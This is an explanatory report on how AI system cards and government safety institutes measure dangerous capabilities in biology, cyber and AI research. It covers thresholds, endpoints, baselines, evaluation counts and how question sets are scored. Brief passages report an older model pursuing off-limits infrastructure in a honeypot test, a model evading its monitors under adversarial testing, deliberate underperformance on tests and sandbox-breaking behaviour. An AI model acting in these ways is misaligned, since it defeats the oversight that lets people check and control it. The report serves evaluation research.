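# What frontier AI system cards and safety institute reports measure when they test for dangerous capabilities

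## System cards, endpoints and the ways AI can contribute to harm

A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how the model performed in safety tests. It usually covers much more than catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3, 2026. Only the first of its seven points is mainly about how much damage the model's abilities could do. The others include the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), how well monitors can follow its written reasoning, and its conduct towards users under 18.

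Tests of those abilities are called dangerous-capability evaluations. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, distinguishes capability, what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, from propensity, what it tends to do by default. Developers often publish results for both together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, gave the model's score for writing software exploits, a measure of capability. It also gave the result of a honeypot test, a measure of propensity, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after off-limits infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The capability results are the relevant ones for judging what an attacker could gain from a model.

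Some governments run their own testing bodies, called safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. These institutes publish findings on individual models and on trends across many models. For example, UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete alone had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

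### How a threshold ties a test result to a safeguard

Most large developers have also published a safety framework, which states in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

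OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model that reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

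A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical for cyber if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if, told only the broad aim, it can work out a new way to attack well-protected systems and carry out the whole attack itself.

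Neither definition contains a test score, which is normal; METR names xAI and Magic as the exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a set of results amounts to the level described, as OpenAI did with Astra. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had decided, from the combined results of several tests, that Astra had reached that level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser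 and a hardened operating system, and Astra produced working chains of exploits against both.

The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra.

### Endpoints and baselines

An endpoint is the quantity a test reports. It is a proxy for a harm that nobody can ethically cause in order to measure it, and some endpoints are much closer proxies than others.

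CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, those odds would mean about 34% of the AI group had.) The endpoint was a feasible document, and making people ill would also require materials, laboratory work, production and release. A different trial, with 153 participants, used an endpoint closer to that harm by having people do the work in a wet lab. It found no significant effect of AI on completing the whole series of stages. This shows that a better document and a finished experiment are separate results, but not that AI makes no difference in the lab, because the models date from mid-2025 and a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect.

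*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that harm often requires someone to complete a whole chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An endpoint can therefore overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger if evaluators put less effort into getting the best out of a model than a determined attacker would, and NIST advises them to allow for that gap when they interpret a result.

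A result also needs a baseline for comparison. Common baselines are the scores of human experts and the performance of people who have only the internet. Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than without it. OpenAI's biology threshold sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021, whereas NIST recommends counting everything attackers can already use, including existing AI models.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a new model appears to add much risk. Suppose a novice's chance of success at some task was 2% with the tools of 2021, 3% with last year's model and 4% with the new one. The new model adds only one percentage point to last year's figure, but the chance has doubled since 2021. Comparing each model only with its predecessor lets a series of small increases pass, even if they add up to a large one. However, comparing every model with the tools of 2021 exaggerates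 what a developer would achieve by withholding the new one, since last year's model is already out.

### Eight contributions to harm

An AI system can help an attacker in quite different ways, and the published tests cover them unevenly. It helps to have names for them:

- Informing: the model explains a technique that an attacker would otherwise have to piece together from specialist papers.
- Coaching: a novice describes a failed experiment, and the model suggests what went wrong and what to try next.
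- Executing: the model itself breaks into a network, from the first scan to the stolen files.
- Designing: the model produces a new piece of malware, or a genome that does not exist in nature.
- Scaling: a gang that could attack ten companies at a time attacks ten thousand with the same staff.
- Widening participation: people who lacked the skill or money to try now make an attempt.
- Concealing: the model disguises an operation so that defenders notice it late or never.
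- Persuading: the model talks an employee into handing over a password, or runs a campaign to mislead voters.

This grouping is new and has no official standing, but most of its parts come from published frameworks. NIST distinguishes models that provide new methods of harm, models that enhance what actors can already do, and models that increase the number of actors who can take part. It also tells developers to consider scale, frequency and cost. NIST announced this guidance, a second public draft, in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and accepted comments until March 15, 2025. Concealment comes from a definition published by CSIS, under which a capability is significantly dangerous if it expands who can reach a harmful outcome or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of reaching it. The distinctions between coaching,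 designing and executing follow OpenAI's biology thresholds. OpenAI classifies helping novices with known threats as High, and classifies enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle with no human involved, as Critical. Persuasion has the least support in the frameworks. METR found it among the risks that only some companies cover, such as Google DeepMind, which calls it harmful manipulation.

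Real cases mix several of these ways of contributing to harm, and each way helps different people. In work that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models of DNA to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300 and got 16 viable viruses. This is a clear example of designing, and it took expert researchers, specially tuned models and a laboratory. A novice would have had little use for the genomes, whereas coaching helps people who know little the most and may not help an expert at all.

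### Expected harm

A simple model shows why it matters which contribution a test picks up:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

The terms correspond roughly to the likelihood and impact of harm, which NIST asks developers to estimate with attention to how many malicious actors there may be. At least one company has used this language in a threshold. Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in the version METR quotes, refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale".

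Suppose 100 actors each make one attempt, with a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 2. AI could raise this to 4 by doubling the chance of success to 4%, or by bringing in another 100 actors of the same ability while the chance stays at 2%. A trial that gives people a task and records how many succeed would detect only the first change, because it measures success per person and the experimenters set the number of participants.

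The newcomers will probably be less able than the people who were already trying. If the extra 100 actors each have a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 2.5, while the average chance per actor falls from 2% to 1.25%. Someone who watched only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

Each contribution mainly affects one or two of the terms. Informing and coaching raise the chance of success. Executing can do the same, and it also makes further attempts easier. Widening participation adds actors. Scaling adds attempts or increases the damage from one success, and designing can increase the damage by making a weapon worse than any known one. Concealing makes an attempt less likely to be stopped and leaves the attacker free to try again. Persuading is harder to place because it may be one step in an attack, a way of recruiting accomplices,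 or the harm itself.

The formula is crude. A single chance of success means little for actors as different as a state laboratory and a lone novice, so a serious estimate would calculate a result for each kind of actor and add them up. How easily the terms change also depends on the field. An attacker with a capable model can repeat a cyberattack with little extra effort or expense, but each attempt with a pathogen uses up materials and takes weeks of work.

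### Five classes of endpoint

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the developers' industry body, sorts safety tests by method into benchmarks, red-teaming (in which experts play the adversary) and controlled trials. System cards, however, report quantities, and one method can produce several. These quantities fall into five classes.

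Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and it is often compared with the score of human experts. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy measures accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Such tests saturate over time, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Task success is the share of tasks that the model completes itself, usually with tools such as a command line. Examples include Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts an attack of many steps. Evaluators often give a model several tries and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time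 has a pass@10 of about 65%. The right choice between these two rates depends on whether a failed attempt has any downside for the attacker.

An uplift trial compares people who have access to AI with a control group that does not. It measures the difference between the groups on an outcome the experimenters choose, such as the share of people who complete a step in a laboratory protocol.

Measures of time, cost or scale cover hours saved, money spent or computation used, and the number of targets reached. The best-known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

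An expert rating is a specialist's judgment, such as how dangerous a model's plan is or how much its advice would help a novice. This class overlaps with uplift trials, since experts may also grade the participants' work.

A score in any class means little unless the reader knows which version of the model produced it. A public model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so developers often test a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training or filters. OpenAI's recent term for such a model is "railfree".

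Testers also tend to start with the tests that take the least effort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a typical order. Developers first compare the new model with an older one that they judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, and after that they may simulate a substantial part of an attack. The early steps are rule-out tests, which means that the developer concludes from a failure that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but learns little from a pass except that a harder test is needed.

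Grey and Segerie object to the first half of that inference. They argue that a test can prove a capability is present but never that it is absent, because a different prompt or tool might bring it out. A model might also underperform on purpose. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to do so undetected.

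## What the published documents report, counted by type of measure

In June 2025, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a count of the biological tests reported in the latest system cards of eight developers. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Ho and Berg wanted to know what evidence developers based such decisions on.

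Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg used "benchmark" to mean a set of closed-ended questions that a computer grades.

The percentages are based on very few tests. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reclassifying one test would change OpenAI's benchmark share by 25 percentage points. One of OpenAI's four tests was a borderline case because it had open-ended questions but an automatic grader. If Ho and Berg had counted it as a benchmark, OpenAI's share would have been 75%. They call their definition of a benchmark conservative and say that most of the evaluations would be benchmarks under a broader one.

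Three question sets came up most often. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, covers general skills in biological research. The third was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Google DeepMind used all three, which lets readers compare its models with those of other developers, something private tests rarely allow. Ho and Berg point out that nobody outside the companies knew how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's trial of planning to acquire a bioweapon, although o4-mini was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.

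Even a test described at some length could be hard to interpret. In that same trial, Anthropic set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline, and people who had only the internet scored 25%, which puts the level at 125%. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. Ho and Berg accept that developers have to keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but the range of a score is hardly one of those details.

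### Developers that report little or nothing

Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from four of the eight developers they reviewed: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, covers more kinds of danger. It compares what seven developers had published about one leading model each in four areas: biology and chemistry, cyber offence, AI research, and scheming or misalignment.

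Anthropic devoted 36 pages of its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to tests for the most serious risks. OpenAI devoted 16 pages to them, Google DeepMind 8 and Meta 1. Meta wrote that it had run expert-designed tests and red-teaming on Llama 4 but gave no numbers. DeepSeek, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported nothing in any of the four areas.

By November, when the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, xAI had published results for Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and cyber. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still reported nothing in any area. Alibaba, which the July table had not covered, also reported nothing. Meta's results were still missing.

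A developer with a blank entry may still have run tests. Before xAI published any results, it wrote in a draft of its safety framework that it had "examined utilizing" four biological evaluations. But outsiders cannot check unpublished results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consider publication especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers often cannot undo their release. Two of the models with blank entries, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, are open-weight.

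Outside testers have filled part of the gap. According to Ho and Berg, analyses by the research organization RAND together covered more than 30 language models. UK AISI tested five models from major developers in May 2024 but did not name them, so readers cannot use its results to fill in a particular developer's blank entry.

### Details missing from the longer reports

STREAM, the proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

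- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how the evaluators built and graded it
- how they ran the model
- how the model scored
- what they compared the score with
- how they interpreted the result

Some criteria are alternatives, and which one applies depends, for example, on whether people or another model graded the answers. The STREAM standard covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy it by fully describing a poor test.

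Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, and the whole group then settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally, fully or in part, but developers usually met far fewer for any single test. The best-described test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another, so the quality of reporting varied even within one document.

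None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. No developer printed an example question from any of its tests or fully described its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that evaluators use to get the best performance from a model. No developer stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. This last omission matters most for decisions about thresholds, because outsiders cannot tell whether the developer would also have accepted a worse result.

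Smaller omissions can also mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggests no improvement. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, which would have hidden a real improvement.

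Google DeepMind reported no human baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the VCT, the experts had taken the harder version. The Future of Life Institute, however, says the same model's documentation includes human and expert baselines. Reed and colleagues checked each test separately, so their account is probably more reliable, but the conflict shows that a table of who reported what can be coarse.

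The comparison covers only three reports from one season. All three came from companies that were already among the most open, so the typical 2025 report was probably worse. The comparison also leaves out uplift trials, red-teaming and everything outside chemistry and biology.

### Seventy-six evaluations by endpoint

The table below sorts tests by type of measure, using the five classes of endpoint introduced earlier. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI research) for the six models whose individual tests the Future of Life Institute named in 2025. Each named test counts once. The count excludes refusal and jailbreak tests, and tests of scheming and other misconduct by the model.

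The classification is new, but it is based on the Institute's lists rather than a fresh count from the system cards, so it omits any test the Institute left out.

| Model | Accuracy | Task success | Uplift trial | Time, cost or scale | Expert rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 4 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
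| Grok 4 (xAI) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| All six | 26 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 76 |

Of the 76 evaluations, 44 measure task success and 26 measure accuracy. These two types make up 92% of the total, so in nearly all of the evaluations the model worked through questions or tasks without a human partner. The only uplift trial is Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial with Claude Opus 4. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Institute listed neither an uplift trial nor expert red-teaming in biology.

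Some of the counting decisions are debatable. Creative Biology, one of Anthropic's tests, counts under accuracy, although Ho and Berg could not tell how open-ended its questions were. Anthropic's survey of how its own staff use the model counts as an expert rating. The count leaves out METR's separate evaluation of o3 because the Institute did not name the tests in it.

The way developers group their tests also affects the totals. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on five collections of capture-the-flag challenges, which count as five evaluations. In these hacking puzzles, the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI tested o3 on a hundred such challenges, also in several categories, but they count as one evaluation. If Anthropic's five collections also counted as one, its total would fall from 22 to 18, and task success would still make up 40 of the 72 evaluations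 overall.

The count of zero for time, cost or scale is less certain than the other totals because the Institute's lists usually name a test without giving its unit. For example, a set of programming tasks scored by how much faster the model made a piece of code would appear here as task success. Still, no developer's list included a test plainly meant to measure what an attack would cost or how many targets it could reach.

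### Biology, cyber and AI research compared

The totals combine three areas that differ widely in the type of measure reported. In biology and chemistry, 23 of 33 evaluations report accuracy. In cyber, 21 of 22 report task success, and in AI research, 17 of 21 do.

Of the 17 biological and chemical evaluations outside Anthropic, 16 are question sets and one is a qualitative assessment by experts at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also gave its models tasks to carry out, such as designing DNA that would get past the screening meant to stop dangerous orders and doing short pieces of computational biology. All four developers therefore published evidence on informing, and some of the questions, such as those on fixing failed experiments, also bear on coaching. Almost all the evidence on executing any part of the biological work came from Anthropic.

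These figures differ from Ho and Berg's because Ho and Berg classified tests by format. Their definition of a benchmark excluded OpenAI's open-ended questions. These questions still measure the quality of the model's answers, so all four of o3's biological tests count as accuracy here.

In cybersecurity tests, evaluators can let the model attempt the attack itself inside a closed computer system. The tests ranged from short puzzles to whole networks. Anthropic used 97 capture-the-flag challenges and three simulated networks for Claude Opus 4, and cyber ranges with 25 to 50 machines each for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on five range scenarios of light to medium difficulty. xAI's question set for Grok 4 is the only cyber evaluation in the table with a reported accuracy.

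Cyber tests thus measure something closer to the harmful act than biology tests do. However, the networks in these ranges are simulated, and the number of tests doesn't show how well they imitate a defended company's network. Although there are many cyber tests, they cover few of the ways a model could contribute to harm. Most measure whether a model can carry out an attack and leave out, for example, whether it enables more people to take part in one.

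The tests of AI research address a different danger, that AI could speed up its own development faster than safeguards can keep up. OpenAI gave GPT-5 real programming jobs, machine-learning competitions and research papers to replicate. Google DeepMind used only one collection, RE-Bench, and ran five of its seven tests because the other two needed internet access, which raised security concerns. Finishing such a task shows that a model can do part of a researcher's job, but the danger depends on how much faster a laboratory with many such models would progress, which these tests don't measure.

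The Institute's tables have no separate area for persuasion. The November table lists Grok 4's persuasion test, a game called MakeMeSay, under scheming and misalignment.

### How the mix changed up to 2026

Ho and Berg describe how reporting on biology grew, though these surveys have no comparable count for the earliest system cards. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 described two or three biological evaluations in several paragraphs. About 15 months later, the card for Claude Opus 4 covered ten in more than ten pages. Two of the three common question sets, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, date from 2024, so developers had more ready-made tests to choose from by then.

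The growth was uneven. OpenAI's biology section for o3 was substantially shorter than those for the earlier o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI had run a trial with people as early as GPT-4, but such trials have remained occasional, while question sets and tasks have become routine.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a wider mix of biology measures. It included expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on writing virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic scenario. It also included separate groups of automated tests for two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

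Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, distinguishes CB-1 from CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The named CB-2 tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will still package their genetic material. These tests measure design ability, while the 2025 question sets mostly measured knowledge. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not reached CB-2.

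The cyber tests stayed in the same class but moved closer to real software. The card for Mythos 5.1 no longer has a section on capture-the-flag challenges among its capability evaluations. It instead has ExploitBench and three other tests involving software flaws, one of which uses Firefox 147. The tests also became larger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by November, Anthropic was testing whether its newest model could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and that the model found 89.6% of them.

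A partner's experience with the same model comes closer to a measure of scale. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for vulnerabilities. Each round of repairs had left fewer bugs to find. The searches were defensive, but an attacker would also care how many usable flaws a model finds in real code.

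Speed became a prominent measure in tests of AI research capability. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported internal measures of how much the model accelerated the company's own work, and tracked an index of general capability over time. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. This is harder to establish than a test score because a company's progress also depends on its staff, computing power and luck, so somebody has to estimate how much of the change is due to AI.

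METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also assessed whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was being developed. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

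UK AISI's estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks was doubling, mentioned earlier, is also part of this shift towards measuring time. Cost still gets little attention. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that the model matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. It presented this under general capabilities, as a gain for customers. The same saving would let an attacker with a fixed budget make about twice as many attempts at a similar task, if safeguards did not stop them.

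Anthropic had also begun to test persuasion on a larger scale than a word game, with an evaluation that scores how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

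Most of these 2026 examples come from Anthropic, so they do not show that the whole industry changed in the same way. For instance, OpenAI based its decision that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber on exploit-writing tasks and expert-led assessments, both already familiar kinds of evidence.

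## Accuracy on questions

Most of the biology and chemistry evaluations counted above report the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly. The meaning of that percentage depends on who wrote the questions, what form the answers had to take, and how the graders treated refusals.

### How a question set becomes a score

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants first drew up threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would go through. In biology these steps ran from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it, and in cybersecurity from scouting a target to acting after breaking in. Writers then drafted questions that an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different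 organizations checked each one.

Because anyone can download the WMDP benchmark, it omits the most dangerous facts and tests closely related knowledge instead. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, so a question may cover one of these components without describing a working weapon. The score is therefore an indirect measure of dangerous capability, because it measures knowledge rather than action, and that knowledge is only related to what an attacker would need.

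The score a model can get by guessing depends on the answer format. WMDP questions have four options, one of them correct, so a model that always guesses will score about 25%. If any of the four options may be true and the model must select exactly the true ones, there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 possible non-empty sets, and guessing scores about 7%. With ten options there are 1,023 sets, and guessing scores about 0.1%.

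The same score can therefore reflect different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model scores 60% and guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer. If k is the share of questions it knows, then on the single-answer version k + (1 − k) × 1/4 = 0.60, so k = 47%. On the version with 15 possible answers, k = 57%. Real models can often eliminate an option or two, so the single-answer format probably overstates their knowledge by more than this.

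Open-ended questions give the model no options to choose from, so guessing almost never works, but somebody has to decide what counts as correct. Graders often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* presents a set of life science research tasks, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the rubric's credit. OpenAI also reports the average credit. A model that earned 69% on every task would have an average of 69% and a pass rate of zero, so a large jump in the pass rate may come from a small improvement in the answers.

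Giving models different tools can distort a comparison of their scores. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology, a question set that tests highly specialized knowledge, from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original score came from a run with web search, which the other models in the comparison did not have, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

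### Refusals

A refusal gets no credit, even if the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories, provides an unusually clear example. It has the same weights as Astra, but OpenAI set it to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on 60 four-option questions that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover tacit knowledge, which people in a field learn from colleagues and practice and seldom write down.

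The published percentages imply the following numbers of questions:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 38 | 47 |
| Refused | 16 | 4 |
| Answered wrongly | 6 | 9 |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score if refused questions are left out | 86.4% | 83.9% |
| Score if refusals count as right | 90.0% | 85.0% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 has a much higher raw score than Astra, but the gap cannot reflect a difference in knowledge because the two models have identical weights. Leaving out the refused questions brings their scores within three points of each other. OpenAI counts refusals as correct on these tests, which gives an upper bound. This is cautious, but it gives a model credit for refusing questions it would have got wrong. It also changes the result here, because both models score below OpenAI's 80% threshold for this set before the adjustment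 and above it afterwards.

SecureBio, which makes several of these question sets, excludes refused questions and calls the result a refusal-corrected score. This works well when models refuse few questions. But in April 2026, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its sets, and scored higher on the rest than a newer model it was testing. At a 90% refusal rate, the score covers only a tenth of the questions, and nobody knows whether those were easier than the ones refused.

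Testing a helpful-only model avoids the problem. OpenAI does this in its tests for the Critical biology threshold, which cover subjects it has trained its models to refuse.

### What the main sets contain

WMDP is the broadest of the well-known question sets and the least practical. It was also designed to test methods that delete hazardous knowledge from a model, and Ho and Berg suspect that this is why many of its questions read like a science quiz.

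LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its questions involve reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning how to clone a gene. In the part called ProtocolQA, the model reads a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, along with the result of following it, and has to say how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

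The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to the work that worries biosecurity experts. Virologists who had a PhD or were close to finishing one wrote its 322 questions, and others reviewed them. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. The writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find online.

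OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench on a similar principle. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several of its steps. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and the failure it caused. The model answers each question by writing a few sentences.

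OpenAI uses VCT, TroubleshootingBench, the Gryphon set and a rewritten ProtocolQA to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold for biology. Astra's results were as follows:

| Set | Questions | Answer format | Expert threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | All true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Short text | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
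| Gryphon set | 60 | One of four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Short text | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on the answers of experts who took the same tests, but calculated them in two ways. For the Gryphon set, it took the most common expert answer to each question and scored those answers as if one person had given them. This is a demanding standard because a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. For the other three sets, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, meaning that about four in five experts scored at or below it.

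These percentiles are based on few people. Thirty-six virologists took VCT, 19 scientists took ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and 12 took TroubleshootingBench, where the 80th percentile depends on about the top three. Whether a model passes can also depend more on the choice of experts and questions than on its score. Astra failed ProtocolQA Open-Ended with 41.4%, a score that would have passed TroubleshootingBench. This pattern is odd because a model trained on the scientific literature ought to find errors in well-known published protocols easier to fix than errors in private ones.

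### Virology scores since 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) results are the most useful, because SecureBio has applied the test to many models and has a human baseline for it. In the 2025 paper on the test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai said that GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median expert. OpenAI's o3 reached 44% by the spring of 2025. In April 2026, a model that SecureBio tested before its release scored higher than every earlier model. Astra scored 57.8% in September. Its successor scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. That score was level with Claude Opus 5.5's and far above the expert baseline, which SecureBio now gives as 21.6%.

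Scores rose from 44% to 61% in about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because the recent scores exclude refused questions and the older ones may not.

Because one mistake loses the whole question, small differences in skill produce large differences in score. A score almost three times the experts' therefore does not mean that the model has three times their knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and mistakes were independent. A model that got 92% of statements right would get 0.92^6 = 61% of the questions right, and an expert who got 78% of statements right would get 0.78^6 = 23%. Both would get most statements right, but the model would still be clearly better, with about a third as many mistakes per statement.

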